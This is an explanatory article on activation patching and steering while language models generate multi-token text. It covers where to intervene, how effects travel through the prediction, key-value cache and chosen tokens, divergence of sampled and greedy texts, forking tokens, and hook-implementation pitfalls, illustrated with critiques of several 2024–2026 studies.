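# When and where to intervene while a language model generates text: activation patching beyond a single token

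## What does it mean to patch a model while it writes?

Activation patching is a way to find which parts of a neural network's computation produce a particular behaviour. An experimenter runs a model on one input and saves some of the intermediate numbers it computes. They then run it on a second input, replace the matching numbers with the saved ones, and look at how the output changes. Researchers also call the technique interchange intervention, causal tracing or resample ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) collects much of the practical advice on it.

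Most of that advice comes from work on predicting a single word. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that almost all research of this kind uses tasks with one-token outputs. A model that writes a paragraph makes a hundred or more predictions, each depending on the words before it, and the experimenter has to choose which predictions to intervene on.

### How a model produces text

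A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector, as the layers update it, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything added so far. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

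Within a layer, the MLP works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. For every token, attention computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, then adds up the corresponding values, giving more weight to closer matches. Hugging Face's *Caching* points out that because no token attends to later ones, a token's representation never changes once the model has processed it. The model can therefore store the keys and values in a key-value cache instead of computing them again.

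*Introduction to pyvene* (Wu, 2024), a tutorial for an intervention library, uses the prompt "The capital of Spain is", which has five tokens. To continue it with "Madrid", a comma and "a", the model first runs the prefill, a single pass over the whole prompt, and then makes one decode step for each further token.

| Pass | Tokens processed | Tokens in the cache afterwards | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
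| Prefill | The, capital, of, Spain, is (positions 1–5) | 5 | Madrid |
| Decode step 1 | Madrid (position 6) | 6 | , |
| Decode step 2 | , (position 7) | 7 | a |

Three new tokens take two decode steps because the prefill yields the first token. The equations in *PrefillShare* (2026), a paper on serving models efficiently, count tokens and steps the same way. The word "a" has no cache entry yet, and the model would compute one in a third decode step if it continued writing.

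At decode step 1, each layer computes a query, a key and a value only for "Madrid". It compares the query with six keys, five from the prompt and one from "Madrid", and adds the new key and value to the cache. It doesn't cache the query because, as Sebastian Raschka's *kv cache* explains, no later token uses it. The cache also doesn't store the residual streams of earlier tokens, so anything the model computed about "Spain" during the prefill can reach decode step 1 only through the stored keys and values or through the choice of "Madrid".

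Each pass ends in a probability distribution, and a decoding rule picks a token from it. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random from the distribution, usually adjusted by temperature and top-p. Temperature divides the logits before the model turns them into probabilities, so a value below 1 favours the likely tokens more strongly and a value above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026), for instance, uses a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, which excludes only the least likely tokens, together holding at most a tenth of the probability.

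When a model samples its tokens, it can write different texts from the same prompt even without a patch. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, had a small model complete each of 61 prompts 20 times at temperature 0.7. For 27 of the prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were false. A difference between one patched text and one unpatched text is therefore weak evidence that the patch had an effect. Experimenters address this by decoding greedily, drawing many texts under each condition, or using the same random numbers for both runs.

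### The experiment with one predicted token

A patch has a layer, a token position and a donor. The target run is the run that the experimenter alters and whose output counts. The donor run supplies the replacement values, and the clean run is the target's run with no intervention at all. In symbols, for layer $\ell$ and position $i$:

$$h_{\ell,i}^{\text{target}} \leftarrow h_{\ell,i}^{\text{donor}}$$

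Here $h$ is usually the residual stream, though an experimenter can also replace a narrower activation, such as the output of one MLP or attention head.

Wu pairs the Spanish prompt with "The capital of Italy is", which differs only at position 4. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the standard three-pass experiment, using a similar pair about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. The clean run on the Spanish prompt should predict "Madrid". The donor run on the Italian prompt should predict "Rome", and the experimenter saves its internal states. The third pass runs the Spanish prompt again with the Italian state inserted at position 4 in one layer. If "Rome" becomes more likely relative to "Madrid", the inserted state carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

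The experimenter then repeats the patch at each layer. Patching position 4 before the first layer is equivalent to typing "Italy" there. Patching it after the last layer has no effect, because no later computation uses position 4. The layers where the effect fades indicate the depth at which the relevant information from the country's name has reached the later position.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) use a more elaborate version of patching in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. Their example prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which has the answer "German", and the donor prompt is about Bill Gates, with the answer "English". In their illustration, the state at Merkel's name is complete after layer 9, meaning that the model still answers "German" when that state is copied unchanged into all later layers at the same position.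 They also found that for most facts the model has at least one other set of layers that can retrieve the fact.

Such redundancy affects which direction of patching is informative. Inserting values from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether those values are enough to restore the behaviour; Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. Noising goes the other way and tests whether the original values were needed to maintain it. The two can disagree. If an output requires components A and B together, restoring A alone achieves nothing, whereas breaking A alone destroys the output. If either component would do, restoring A succeeds and breaking A has no visible effect. With two well-formed prompts, one patch can bear on both questions, since the Italian state may break "Madrid" and bring about "Rome" in the same pass. (Heimersheim and Nanda use "clean" for the prompt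 that shows the behaviour, even when it is the donor, so their "clean" is not always the clean run defined above.)

### What a longer output leaves open

Hochman and colleagues study only single-word answers under greedy decoding, so there is one forward pass to patch and one distribution to read. If the model keeps writing after "Madrid" or "Rome", the experimenter has several more choices to make, including which pass to patch and which distribution to read.

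A patch applied during the prefill happens once, so the experimenter must decide whether to keep patching during decoding. At decode step 1, the target run processes a new token at position 6, which is past the end of the donor prompt. The donor run must therefore also continue to supply a state for that position. If it generates freely, it will process "Rome" where the target run has "Madrid", and its state will reflect that different word as well as the difference the experimenter meant to study. The experimenter can instead feed the donor run "Madrid", but then the donor is processing a text it would not have written. If the two runs write different texts, their positions may also stop corresponding after a few sentences. Position 30 may fall in the middle of a date in one text and at the start of a sentence in the other.

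The yardstick goes as well. Comparing the logits of "Madrid" and "Rome" makes sense at the position where the capital's name belongs and almost nowhere else. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* distinguishes two replacements, both of which use KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Next-token patching compares predictions one step at a time; joint-token patching compares the probabilities of whole answers of *n* tokens. These need not agree, because the probability of a whole text is a product of conditional probabilities,

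$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid X)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid X, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

where $X$ is the prompt and $y_t$ the token written at step $t$. Every factor depends on the tokens before it. A patch that changes only $y_1$ can therefore change all the later factors, even if it has no other influence on them.

### Where the patch can go

An experimenter has six main options in the Spanish example. The last column assumes that the model finishes its prefill normally before the experimenter intervenes on a decode step or the cache.

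| Option | What the donor's values replace | First token that can change |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt positions | States at positions 1–5, during prefill | Madrid |
| Last prompt position | State at position 5, "is", during prefill | Madrid |
| One decode step | State at position 6 only | the comma |
| A window of steps | States at positions 6 and 7, then no more | the comma |
| Every step | States at position 6 and every later position | the comma |
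| Cache entries only | Stored keys and values for positions 1–5, after prefill | the comma |

The first two are prompt-only patches. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, studied models that can answer either directly or after writing out their reasoning. Where one mode satisfied an instruction and the other failed it, Senthil Kumar took the output of one component in one layer from the passing mode's prefill and inserted it at every aligned prompt position of the failing mode's prefill. The model then wrote its whole response afresh, and an automatic checker scored it. This design can recover what the model encoded while processing the prompt, but not anything it would have worked out during the reasoning.

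A narrower patch can still be used to study a long output. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) prompts a model with the first line of a rhyming couplet and replaces the state at one position, either the line's last word or the line break after it, with the state from a donor line that has a different rhyme. The paper then examines whether the whole second line, most of which comes before its rhyme word, now leads up to the donor's rhyme.

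*Beyond the Readout* (2026), a study of how models represent numbers, patches the last prompt position after layer 43 and keeps the resulting cache. It then supplies the same first digit in both conditions and reads the next prediction without patching again. Because the text is identical, any difference in that prediction must have come through the cache. The patch changes only part of the cache entry at its position, since the model had already computed the keys and values up to layer 43 before the patch was applied.

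To patch a model while it writes, Akarlar chooses a layer and a generation step and replaces the residual stream there at the newest token only. The donor and target are two completions sampled from the same prompt, one correct and one false. Akarlar patches single steps and also windows of one to four steps starting at decode step 1. An every-step patch extends such a window to the end of the text, and papers should state whether it also covers the prompt. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) states this for steering, a related intervention, which it applies in one setting to all tokens including the prompt and in another to generated tokens only.

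Replacing cache entries changes only what the newest token can read from earlier positions, without directly editing that token's own residual stream. In Loos and Eberle's experiments, the donor is a version of the same model with extra training, and it processes the same text. They use three levels of coverage. The narrowest replaces the entries for every prompt token except the last (positions 1–4 in the Spanish example). The target model then processes the last token, "is", using the donor's cache, so even the first new token can change. The next level also replaces the entry for "is", so both models have to process that token. The donor supplies the keys and values for the cache, and the target's logits determine the first word of the answer. The widest level does the same for every generated token.

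### Steering

Many of the experiments on timing use steering instead of patching. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's state,

$$h'_{\ell,i} = h_{\ell,i} + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ the strength. A common way to obtain $v$, described by Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, is to average the model's states over examples that show a behaviour, average them again over examples that do not, and subtract. A patch discards the target's state and puts in one that the model really computed on some other input. Steering keeps the target's state and pushes it, possibly further than any ordinary input would.

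*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares activation patching with steering. In one condition, it replaces a state from a "shuffled" prompt, once, with the state that the correct prompt produces. In another, it adds a steering vector for the task, once, at the same layer. If steering worked simply by reproducing the correct prompt's state, the replacement should work too.

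Steering studies are relevant to timing because steering also requires choosing which passes to intervene on. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) compares steering at constant strength at every step with steering that weakens as the text grows. Zhu and Zhu start at the last prompt token and stop after one token or a few, and report that this often keeps much of the control they get from steering throughout. A brief patch could plausibly have lasting effects too. The specific durations are harder to apply to patching, because Zhu and Zhu chose the strength separately for each duration and found that stronger steering partly makes up for a shorter duration. A patch that replaces a state outright has no strength to increase.

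## How does one intervention change the tokens that follow?

A patch changes the activations at one position in one layer, but it can affect hundreds of later tokens by three routes. If the model predicts the next token from the patched state, the patch can change that prediction (the prediction route). The layers above the patch also compute their keys and values from the patched state, so later positions that attend to them take in different information (the cache route). If the patch leads the model to choose a different token, the model then processes that token as input (the token route). Zhu and Zhu suggest that brief steering could shape later text through both the representations it alters and the words it changes.

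### Where each route is open

In the prompt "The capital of Spain is", a patch at "Spain" can change the first new word because the position of "is" attends to the altered keys and values at "Spain" during the same prefill. The patch can't act through the prediction made at "Spain", because the model discards every prediction in the prompt except the one after "is".

| Patched position | Prediction route | Cache route | Token route |
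|---|---|---|---|
| "Spain", early in the prompt | Closed | Open from the prefill onwards | Opens once the cache route has changed a chosen token |
| "is", last in the prompt | Can change the first new token | Open from the first decode step | Opens if the first new token changes |
| "Madrid", a generated token | Can change the token after it | Open from the next decode step | Opens if the token after "Madrid" changes |

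The patched layer also determines which cache entries change. As in *Beyond the Readout*, a patch to the residual stream after layer $\ell$ alters that position's cache entries only from layer $\ell+1$ upwards. Later positions attend to these entries in layer $\ell+1$, which changes their own residual streams and therefore their own keys and values from layer $\ell+2$ upwards.

A patch after the final layer alters no cache entries. If an experimenter applies one at "is" in "The capital of Spain is" and the model writes "Rome", it continues as it would have if someone had typed "The capital of Spain is Rome". A patch after an early layer can produce the same first word but also alter cache entries in most layers, so the text that follows can differ even if a one-token measure gives the same result for both patches.

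The effect of an altered cache entry also depends on the token that attends to it, so the same change can affect one later token strongly and the next hardly at all. Zhu and Zhu prove that changing one existing token's state can give the same output as adding a word to the prompt, for one attention head with the surrounding states fixed and under a condition on the weights. The match is exact only for a certain set of queries. For other queries, the possible error grows in proportion to their distance from that set.

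### Direct and total effects

To separate the routes, an experimenter has to hold something fixed. Let $P_0$ be the clean run's probabilities and $P_1$ the patched run's. The direct effect at step $t$ is the difference between

$$P_1(\cdot\mid X,y_{<t}) \quad\text{and}\quad P_0(\cdot\mid X,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the same preceding tokens in both runs. The total effect on the text is the difference between the distributions of whole outputs,

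$$P_1(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid X) \quad\text{and}\quad P_0(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid X),$$

when each run continues from its own tokens.

"Direct" here means only that the effect bypasses the chosen tokens. If an experimenter patches "is" once, the direct effect reaches the first new token through the prediction route and every later token through the cache. If the experimenter patches at every step, the direct effect at a later step combines what comes through the cache with the effect of that step's patch.

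Causal mediation analysis makes the same distinction. It separates the part of a treatment's effect that passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator, from the part that does not. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied it to language models, treating components such as neurons and attention heads as mediators. For a patch during generation, the treatment is the patch and the mediator is the text written so far. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) distinguishes a controlled direct effect, in which the experimenter sets the mediator to a chosen value, from a natural direct effect, in which the mediator takes the value it would have had without the treatment. Feeding the same chosen text to the patched and clean runs measures the controlled direct effect, and averaging this measurement over texts sampled from the clean run gives the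 natural direct effect.

These effects do not always add up as one might expect. Suppose the clean run always writes "Madrid", the patched run always writes "Rome", and the outcome is the probability that the next sentence mentions the Colosseum. The numbers are invented:

| | After "Madrid" | After "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the patch | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| With the patch | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The total effect is 0.70. Adding the patch while keeping the word "Madrid" contributes 0.10, and then changing the word to "Rome" contributes 0.60. In the opposite order, changing the word contributes 0.30 and adding the patch contributes 0.40. Both orders add up to the total, but measuring each change alone gives 0.10 for the patch and 0.30 for the word, which misses the 0.30 that requires both.

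*Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) defines direct and indirect effects so that they sum to the total effect, which gives 0.40 and 0.30 in this example. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) points out that the definitions in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* are guaranteed to do this only in linear models. Language models are not linear, so any figure for a direct or indirect effect needs a note of what the experimenter held fixed.

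### How quickly two texts part

A small direct effect at each step soon separates two sampled texts. Total variation measures the effect at one step:

$$d=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w \lvert P_1(w)-P_0(w)\rvert .$$

It is the share of probability that the patch moves from some tokens to others. Even if the experimenter pairs the two runs' random draws as favourably as possible at each step, the runs choose the same token with probability at most $1-d$. If $d$ stays constant while the texts agree, they remain identical for $T$ tokens with probability

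$$(1-d)^T .$$

For $d=0.02$, 36% of the pairs still match after 50 tokens and 1.8% after 200. Half have diverged by token 35. In real text, $d$ varies because the model puts nearly all its probability on one token at some steps and spreads it over several at others, so the experimenter multiplies together each step's value of $1-d$.

Independent sampling separates texts much faster, even without a patch. Suppose two runs of the same unpatched model each choose between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. They match with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. After ten such choices, only 14% of pairs are still identical. If a patch changes one run's probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12, the chance of a match at one step falls only to 80.4%.

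Even with favourable pairing, divergence can overstate the total effect. For example, suppose every token is a choice between two words, with probabilities 0.50 and 0.50 in the clean run and 0.52 and 0.48 in the patched run, regardless of the preceding tokens. Then $d=0.02$ again, and 64% of pairs diverge within 50 tokens. But the total variation distance between the two distributions of complete 50-token texts is only about 0.11, because many pairs diverge even though each run was about equally likely to produce either text.

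Greedy decoding has no random draws to pair. The text changes only when the patch puts a different token at the top, so even a tiny shift in probability may change the rest of the text, while a large one may have no effect. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran models on the same prompts in two 16-bit number formats that round differently. Across six models, 49% to 100% of the prompts produced different texts. For TinyLlama, a small model, 59 of 100 prompts produced different texts. The median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001 in those cases and about 5.9 in matched cases where the texts agreed.

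More precise arithmetic makes greedy text more reproducible. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared one reasoning model's greedy answers to maths problems across system configurations. Over 90% of the examples diverged in a 16-bit format, and 2.2% did in a 32-bit format. An experimenter who compares a clean greedy text with a patched one should therefore use the same number format and batch size for both. A null patch, which inserts the values the target run would have had anyway, can show whether the patching code changes the text.

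### After the divergence point

Once the texts differ, comparing the two runs position by position no longer isolates the patch. Let $y^1$ be the patched run's preceding tokens and $y^0$ the clean run's. The difference between their next predictions is

$$\big[P_1(\cdot\mid y^1)-P_0(\cdot\mid y^1)\big]+\big[P_0(\cdot\mid y^1)-P_0(\cdot\mid y^0)\big],$$

with the prompt left out for brevity. The first bracket is a direct effect, measured on the patched run's text. The second contains no patched prediction. It is the difference that the clean model would show if someone simply typed the other words. Hidden states have the same problem, as with "Rome" and "Madrid" at position 6.

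In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model under greedy decoding. They made a very small random change to the prompt's embeddings, the vectors the model starts with, and compared the resulting runs. In roughly 90% of pairs, both runs chose the same tokens at first, and the distance between their hidden states stayed small or shrank. Once one run chose a different token, the distance rose rapidly. A large difference in hidden states at position 300 may therefore come almost entirely from differences in the tokens the runs chose.

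### How much passes through the cache?

The clearest measurement comes from *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), which shortened the written reasoning of Qwen3 models by steering them at paragraph breaks. Such models often start a new paragraph with "Wait" and then recheck their work. The steering vector makes them more likely to continue the solution. A single weak edit at a break just before "Wait" reduced the share of continuations that began with doubt from 96.5% to 74.2%. A random vector of the same length reduced it only to 94.1%.

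Vitenko tested how repeated edits affect later tokens through the cache, using 789 answers (1.93 million tokens) that the smallest model had written while steered at every paragraph break. The model processed the same tokens twice, once with steering and once without, and Vitenko compared each token's probability in the two runs. About 1% of the tokens came directly after a steered break, and steering changed their probabilities by a median factor of 793. Steering could affect the other tokens only through the cache. For those tokens, the median ratio between the probabilities in the two runs was 1.00, with 99.1% of the ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 and only 30 above 10.

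The cache effect was small in this experiment, but the remaining 0.9% still amounts to about 17,000 tokens, or roughly 22 per answer, whose probability changed by about a fifth or more. Vitenko steered about 70% of the way up the model, so the edits could alter cache entries only in the layers above that point. A patch in an early layer can alter cache entries in more layers. The replay also used text that the model had already written under steering, so it cannot show how the same cache would affect a different text.

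A word ban in the same study is evidence that the token route matters. Vitenko prevented the model from opening a paragraph with any of eight doubt words, at the same positions and on the same schedule as the steering. The ban restricts which tokens the model may choose without editing the hidden states. On 400 maths questions, it shortened the output by 24.8%, compared with 32.2% for full-strength steering, so much of the shortening can come from different words alone. Steering and the ban may lead to different replacement words, so the gap between the two results does not measure the effect of the cache route.

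The cache may matter more when an experimenter intervenes more often. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that the effects of repeated activation steering accumulate across layers and steps, and that editing the cache once after prefill avoids this. Vitenko found no such build-up, but steered only at paragraph breaks, about 3–5% of tokens.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, separated the effect of the generated text from that of the ongoing intervention. They steered Llama-3.3-70B at every generated token towards topics unrelated to the question. In 3.8% of answers, the model broke off, started again and did better despite the steering. They then gave the first 500 to 2,000 characters of such answers to the same model without steering. The off-topic text alone was enough to trigger a restart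 in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% under steering. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering.

It was harder to explain by text alone why the model stayed on topic after correcting itself. McKenzie and colleagues kept steering active and compared continuations after different openings. The average relevance score was 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own corrected text. An on-topic context accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the correction's particular wording or from something else inside the model. Because steering stayed active throughout, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cache.

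### Forking tokens

If most of an effect travels through chosen tokens, it matters a lot which token changes. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) proposed that a few "forking tokens" decide how a text turns out. They took one answer from GPT-3.5 and, at each position, tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations for each, and recorded the final answers.

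In one example, the model had to identify an actress born on a certain date. Early in the answer it could write "Mia" or "Robin", and the two names led to completely different distributions of final answers. One less obvious fork came in a word problem about electricity use, where an opening bracket made "$3,528" the most common final answer and "by" made it "$504". The study detected at least one abrupt change in 63% of the answers in a letter-joining task, 27% in a set of school maths problems and none in a coin-flip task, with 30 questions per task.

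Thirty samples leave considerable noise, however. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with two newer 8-billion-parameter models, drawing 200 samples at each position, and 1,000 for some questions. With more samples, the distribution of final answers varied smoothly along most of the text and changed sharply only at sparse forking points. Much of the apparent sensitivity to individual tokens in small samples was sampling noise, which fell as one over the square root of the number of samples. The models answered only multiple-choice questions, so forks in open-ended writing may look different.

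*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) found that the most common forking tokens in solutions to competition maths problems were variables, digits and operators, and that 83% of the forking points came in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after one. The method selects these points using the model's confidence, which is less direct evidence than resampling the outcomes at every position.

For patching, a fork is a place where a small direct effect can have a large total effect. If a patch changes one token's probabilities and the clean model writes the rest, the distribution of final outcomes changes by

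$$\Delta o=\sum_w \big[P_1(w)-P_0(w)\big]\,o_w,$$

where $o_w$ is the distribution of outcomes after token $w$. In a physics question from the 2024 study, GPT-3.5 gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29% as the first digit of its result. If a patch moved ten percentage points from "9" to "8", and each digit always led to a different final answer, the patch would move ten points between those answers without any help from the cache. The same shift between two synonyms might leave the final answers as they were. An average effect per token would count the two shifts equally.

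### When a change dies out

Under greedy decoding, a change can fade before it alters any token. Jaca and colleagues tested this by altering a prompt and limiting how many recent tokens the model could attend to. With a very short window, the altered prompt quickly produced different tokens. With a medium window, the first new tokens stayed the same, the prompt then dropped out of the window, and the runs did not diverge during the experiment. Traces of the change could still pass through the cached states of the tokens in between, but they were too weak to change which token the model chose. With a large window, the model could still attend to the prompt, and the runs diverged after a delay.

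A change can also fade within a single forward pass. In the same model, a small perturbation grew in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. With greedy decoding, what remains is more likely to alter the text when the top two tokens have similar probabilities. Sampling makes the runs with and without the change more likely to diverge, because even a slight shift in the distribution can lead to a different token at any step.

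Two texts can also diverge and still reach the same result. Du and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model write short programs in both number formats. Only 26.2% of the programs were identical token for token, but 97.6% had the same outcome when run. Switching formats had a larger effect on school maths problems, changing whether the final answer was correct for 19% of the prompts.

Experiments that insert errors into a model's written reasoning test only the influence that passes through the tokens, since they edit the text and leave the network untouched. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three results. Given a false statement about which part of a cell produces energy, for example, the model may ignore it and continue correctly, correct it explicitly, or follow it to a wrong answer. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) inserted wrong numbers into a 7-billion-parameter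 model's solutions to school maths problems. An error at the second of four steps reduced accuracy by 14.64%, and one at the last step reduced it by 51.69%. The paper attributes the difference to the model's growing commitment to its line of reasoning, but an error in the last step also leaves little text in which to correct it.

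## What does patching only the prompt test?

If a prompt-only patch changes the answer, changing the prompt's activations was enough to change it, because the model then generated the text without further intervention. This result is trivial when the patch replaces every prompt activation before the first layer, since that amounts to giving the model the donor's prompt. The experiment is informative when the patch covers less, such as one position or the output of one component, because it then shows how small a change to the prompt's activations can redirect the whole text.

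### The last prompt token

A patch at the last prompt token, such as "is" in the Spanish example, can act through both the first prediction and the cache. That position can attend to the whole prompt, so its state can combine information from all of it. In chat prompts, the final tokens are usually markers that open the assistant's turn. These markers are the same for every question, so they are easy to match between runs.

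Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, compared target positions on 64 school maths questions. They inserted donor states at each position of the prompt and measured

$$\text{patch effect}=\frac{p-\tilde p}{\tilde p},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the target's original answer token before the patch and $\tilde p$ its probability afterwards. A fall from 0.90 to 0.05 gives an effect of 17. The last position consistently had the largest effect. The measure favours that position, however, because the model makes the prediction there. An earlier position could matter more for the fifth sentence than for the first word, and this test would miss it.

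A changed answer also does not show whether the patch worked through the first word or through the cache. Zhu and Zhu steer briefly, starting at the same token, and say that their behavioural experiments do not separate these explanations. One way to separate them is to replace the prompt's cache entries while leaving the first prediction to the target.

### Keeping the patch inside the prompt

Experimenters usually apply a patch with a forward hook, a function that the PyTorch library runs whenever a chosen part of the network produces an output. The hook can replace that output. Wu points out that an ordinary hook does not track state or time, and the pyvene library adds this tracking. If a model writes 200 tokens, a hook on one layer runs 200 times, once during the prefill and once at each of the 199 decode steps.

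Senthil Kumar handles this by checking the length of the input. The prefill contains many tokens and a decode step contains one, so the hook changes nothing when the length is 1. Without this check, the hook could write stored prompt activations onto every generated token. This re-broadcast error would turn a prompt-only patch into one that inserts the same donor state at every step. In the Spanish example, a hook meant to insert the donor's state at "is" would also insert it at "Madrid", at the comma and at "a".

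Some studies intentionally continue the intervention during generation. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps hooks active in three layers and adds its steering vectors again at every step. The code for this design can differ from the code for patching only the prompt by a single condition, so the description "we added a hook at layer 20" is incomplete because it leaves out whether the hook stays active during generation.

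The length check can fail too. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) fills the cache with all of the prompt except its last token, then processes that token alone as the first steered step. This suits its aim of steering only while the model writes. In a prompt-patching experiment with the same set-up, a hook that skips inputs of length 1 would skip the last prompt token. Comparing each token's position in the whole text with the prompt's length is safer.

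The cache setting matters as well. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes the cache as a way to speed up decoding, and without hooks, turning it off should change little except the running time. But a model without a cache processes the whole text again for each new token, which changes what a hook does:

| Instruction to the hook | With a cache | Without a cache |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the last position on the first pass only | Patches "is"; the altered cache entries remain | Patches "is"; the next pass computes "is" again without the patch |
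| Patch the last position on every pass | Patches "is", "Madrid" and the comma in turn; all the altered entries remain | Patches "is", "Madrid" and the comma in turn; only the newest token is patched at any time |
| Patch position 5 of the text whenever a pass includes it | Patches "is" once; the altered entries remain | Patches "is" on every pass |

Specifying position 5 patches only the prompt, with or without a cache. An instruction to patch the last position does so only if the model uses a cache and the hook stops after the first pass. Without a cache, applying that instruction on every pass produces a moving patch without raising an error. The length check doesn't prevent this, because every pass contains more than one token.

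If the hook stops after the first pass and there is no cache, the patch directly affects only the first new token, and any later change must come through that token. This would be a mistake in a prompt-only experiment, but it is a useful comparison when done on purpose. The difference between this run and the properly cached one shows what the altered cache entries add.

A null patch detects the re-broadcast error, since copying the state for "is" onto "Madrid" will probably disrupt the text even if the state came from the target. It can't detect a patch that disappears too early, because a null patch should have no effect anyway. To check for that, one can give the patched model the same first token with and without a cache and compare its predictions for the second token, which should agree up to rounding.

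### Matching prompts of different lengths

Suppose the donor prompt is "The capital of the Czech Republic is", with one token per word. Matching positions from the start would put the state for "Czech", the fifth token, at "is" in the prompt about Spain. Matching from the end pairs "is" with "is", but also pairs "Republic" with "Spain" and "Czech" with "of". An experimenter who wants to transfer only the country would choose the pair by hand, usually taking the last token of each name.

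Batching adds another complication because software pads the shorter prompts with extra tokens. If the padding comes at the end, the last position in a shorter prompt holds a padding token. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) therefore adds its steering vector once, at the final non-padding token, before the model writes any of its answer. Mehrafarin and colleagues place their patches by the same rule.

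Senthil Kumar matched positions from the start, up to the length of the shorter prompt, and verified for all 541 prompts in the study that the user's words begin at the same position in both modes. The words therefore line up, but patching the states at those words has an effect only if the states differ between the modes.

### The Qwen3 thinking-mode study

Senthil Kumar's prompts come from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas" or a minimum number of words. Switching Qwen3 models' thinking mode on or off changed the pass/fail result on 10–20% of the prompts. Thinking tended to help with "planning" constraints, which require counting or coordination across the answer, and to hurt "precision" constraints, which a single wrong character can break. Senthil Kumar defined these categories after looking at the Qwen3 results.

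The patching experiment used four model sizes, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and 215 cases in which only one mode satisfied a constraint. The passing run was always the donor, so the 59 planning cases received states from the thinking mode and the 156 precision cases received states from the direct mode. The target generated up to 4,096 tokens by greedy decoding, and the patch counted as a success if the final answer satisfied the constraint that the target had failed without the patch.

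Patches restored an average of 32–58% of precision cases and 14–40% of planning cases, depending on model size, across layers and the attention and MLP components. The gap was widest in the 14-billion-parameter model, at about 30 percentage points. Senthil Kumar considers the gap consistent with the idea that planning depends more on what the model computes while it reasons, which a prompt-only patch cannot transfer.

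The prompt templates printed in the paper undermine this interpretation. The direct-mode prompt is the thinking-mode prompt with an empty reasoning block added at the end, and the experiment patched the positions that the two prompts share. Since no token attends to later ones, the states at those positions should be identical in both modes. Apart from rounding, each patch therefore replaced the target's values with the same values.

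The changed answers then need another explanation, and rounding may be one. The experiment used a 16-bit number format, and small rounding differences can redirect a long greedy text, as Du and colleagues found. Some failing cases might also have passed if rerun in the patching set-up without a patch, but the paper reports no such rerun. The results look much as they would if the location of the patch made no difference. Success rates for attention and MLP patches differed by at most 1.2 points, patches to the whole residual stream did about as well, and the gap between planning and precision changed little with depth. In cases that at least one attention or MLP patch restored, about 77% of the attention and MLP patches did so.

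The gap could come from the constraints. A slightly different text may easily avoid the one comma that broke a rule, but is less likely to reach a required word count by chance. To transfer a real difference between the modes, an experimenter would have to patch positions where the two modes' states differ, for example by matching the last tokens of the two prompts.

Even if the donor's states do differ, a restored answer would show only that the inserted values were sufficient in combination with everything the patch left unchanged. A patch across all prompt positions can't identify which word mattered, and success at one layer doesn't mean that the model first computed the information there. The scoring is also narrow, so when a prompt has several constraints, an answer that counts as restored may still fail one of the others.

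### From written reasoning to a direct answer

The donor state for a prompt-only patch can also come from text the model has generated. Mehrafarin and colleagues took states from a donor run, in which the model reasoned step by step, and inserted them at the end of the target run's prompt, which told the model to give only the final number. They used the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

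Each patch replaced the residual stream at the target's last prompt position in one layer with the state of one reasoning token from the same layer. The target then generated up to 400 tokens by greedy decoding. The experiment covered every token of the written reasoning, in every second layer and the last layer.

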